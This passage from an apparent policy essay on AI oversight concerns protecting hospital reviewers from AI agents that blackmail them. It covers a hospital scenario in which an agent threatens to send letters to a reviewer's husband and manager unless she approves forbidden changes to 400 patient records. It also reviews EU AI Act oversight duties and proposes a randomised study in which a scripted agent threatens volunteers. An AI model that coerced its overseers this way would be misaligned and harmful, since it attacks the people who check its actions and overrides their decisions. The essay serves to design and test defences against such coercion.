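At minute 8, a colleague comes to sit with the reviewer. The officer reminds her of the hospital's promise and asks whether she wants to speak to her husband before anyone else does.

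At minute 10, the deadline passes. If the agent was bluffing, nothing happens, but if it had already passed the letters to an outside service, they may still reach her husband and manager. The hospital's promise binds her manager but not her husband, so her marriage may suffer even if the protocol protects the patients.

She might instead approve the request at minute 3 and tell nobody. Her approval would have no effect for four hours. During that time, a second decider at another hospital would see a form proposing changes to 400 records without a doctor's order, and would probably refuse. The agent might then send the letters even though she had done what it asked. She could report everything in the morning without facing discipline. If the second decider also approved, anyone who noticed the missing order before the hold ended could still cancel the change.

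### What existing rules require

The EU's AI Act already supports parts of this protocol. Article 14, as published by the European Commission, includes powers to override and halt a system, which fit the proposal for instant refusals and pauses. But the article does not require a hold on approvals.

Article 14 does require a two-person check for remote biometric identification (recognising people at a distance, for example by their faces). Nobody may act on a match until at least two people with the necessary competence, training and authority have separately verified it. The rule does not apply to law enforcement, migration, border control or asylum where EU or national law considers it disproportionate, although some of the most serious uses are in those fields.

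That check is weaker against threats than the second decider proposed here. A recital in the Act, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces, allows one of the two people to be the system's operator. The article doesn't stop the second person from seeing the system's messages or knowing what the first person decided. The check was designed to catch false matches, and a second look at the same evidence may be enough for that.

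The European Commission's *Article 26* page lists further duties for organisations that use high-risk systems. They must give overseers "the necessary support", which could include a promise to stand by blackmailed staff, though the article doesn't mention one. They must also keep the system's logs for at least six months, which would help investigators. Before using such a system at work, employers must inform the affected workers and their representatives, and could agree on the promise with them then.

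None of these duties applies yet. The EU postponed them through an amendment that entered into force on 27 July 2026, six days before many of them would have taken effect, according to the National Law Review. Under the European Commission's *Timeline for the Implementation of the EU AI Act*, they will now apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in the Act's Annex III, which include biometric identification, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI in regulated products such as medical devices. An agent that edits patient records would have to comply only if it falls into one of these groups, so the hospital can't assume that the law will protect its reviewer.

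### Practising without tricking people

Reviewers need to practise the protocol, but surprise tests could tire or upset them. Google's *On Fire Drills and Phishing Tests* (2024) compares phishing tests with early fire drills, which were sometimes held without warning and were more likely to injure people than to improve their chances of survival. Phishing tests make employees feel tricked by the security team and burden that team with needless reports. Google recommends sending messages that are openly labelled as drills and ask staff to practise reporting them.

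Labelling every drill also reduces the risk that a reviewer will mistake a real threat for a test, because any unlabelled threat is then real. An attacker could copy the label, so drills should run on a separate training system where approvals have no effect. Staff should treat any "drill" on the live system as a real threat.

The National Academies' *School Active Shooter Drills* (2025) gives similar advice for American schools. It recommends announcing drills, avoiding deception and realistic simulations, and checking afterwards on people who may be distressed. The evidence behind this advice is limited and mixed, and the committee considers schools fundamentally different from workplaces such as hospitals. But deception has no proven benefit that would justify the distress. According to CALÓ News, committee member Heinze said there was no evidence that deceptive tactics make students or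 staff feel better prepared.

### A randomised drill to test the protocol

Announced practice teaches people the steps, but it can't show whether they would follow those steps under pressure. A research study could test this better if volunteers agreed beforehand to face pressure at an unannounced moment. They would spend two hours checking an AI agent's requests against a written policy, using invented patient records. During the session, the agent would ask for something the policy forbids. It would threaten to cancel the volunteer's £20 bonus and reveal their practice-test mistakes to the other participants unless the volunteer approved the request within ten minutes.

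The threat study could use five groups, modeled on those in *AI Watchdog* (2026). In that experiment, everyone faced a manipulative AI, and the help they got was randomly assigned. Some people learned about manipulative tactics beforehand, while others got a prompt to reconsider during the conversation. In one group, the conversation stayed blocked until people typed a response to the prompt. The control group got no help.

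| Group | What happens after the threat |
|---|---|
| Usual practice | Volunteers work alone, and approvals take effect at once |
| Briefing | The same, but volunteers have had a short lesson on threats |
| Wait | Volunteers work alone and can cancel an approval for 20 minutes |
| Colleague | Approvals take effect at once, but volunteers can call someone who has not seen the messages |
| Full protocol | Volunteers have the wait, a second decider, a duty officer, a specialist to call and the handover rule |

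Comparing the wait group with the usual-practice group would test whether fear drives the decision, because waiting gives volunteers no new information. The colleague group would help show whether consulting a colleague improves decisions, which the nurse studies left open. Some people will approve a forbidden request by mistake, so each volunteer should get forbidden requests both with and without a threat, in random order.

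If 20 percent of the usual-practice group gave in and a measure halved that rate, the study would need about 200 people per group to have an 80 percent chance of detecting the difference. That makes 1,000 volunteers in all, so several employers would have to take part.

The researchers should record separately whether the volunteer approves the forbidden request and whether the action goes through, because a second decider could block every bad approval without making anyone better at resisting threats. They should also include a genuine emergency and count how often each group wrongly refuses or delays it, since a protocol that blocks everything would otherwise look perfect. They could also use two measures Google suggests for drills, the time from opening the message to the first report and the number of reports after 1, 4, 8 and 24 hours. The later counts would show whether people who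 gave in reported it the next day.

Before the session, volunteers would learn that it includes threats and that some messages may be false, but not when to expect them. They could leave at any time with full pay, and their employer would never learn who took part or who gave in. The threats should not mention anyone's family, health or real secrets. They should be fixed texts approved by an ethics board, because a live model might improvise something crueller. *Scaling public input on AI policy with pluralistic agents* (2026) describes an experiment with human participants in which the agent's instructions forbade it to threaten, deceive or manipulate them.

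Immediately afterwards, the researchers would ask volunteers whether they had believed the threat, then explain which messages were false and pay everyone the full bonus. Volunteers could withdraw their data. The researchers would contact them after a day and after a month to ask about distress, and would stop the study if too many reported it.

Because so little is at stake, the differences between groups would be more informative than the share of people who gave in. But a measure that protects people from losing £20 might fail when they could lose much more.
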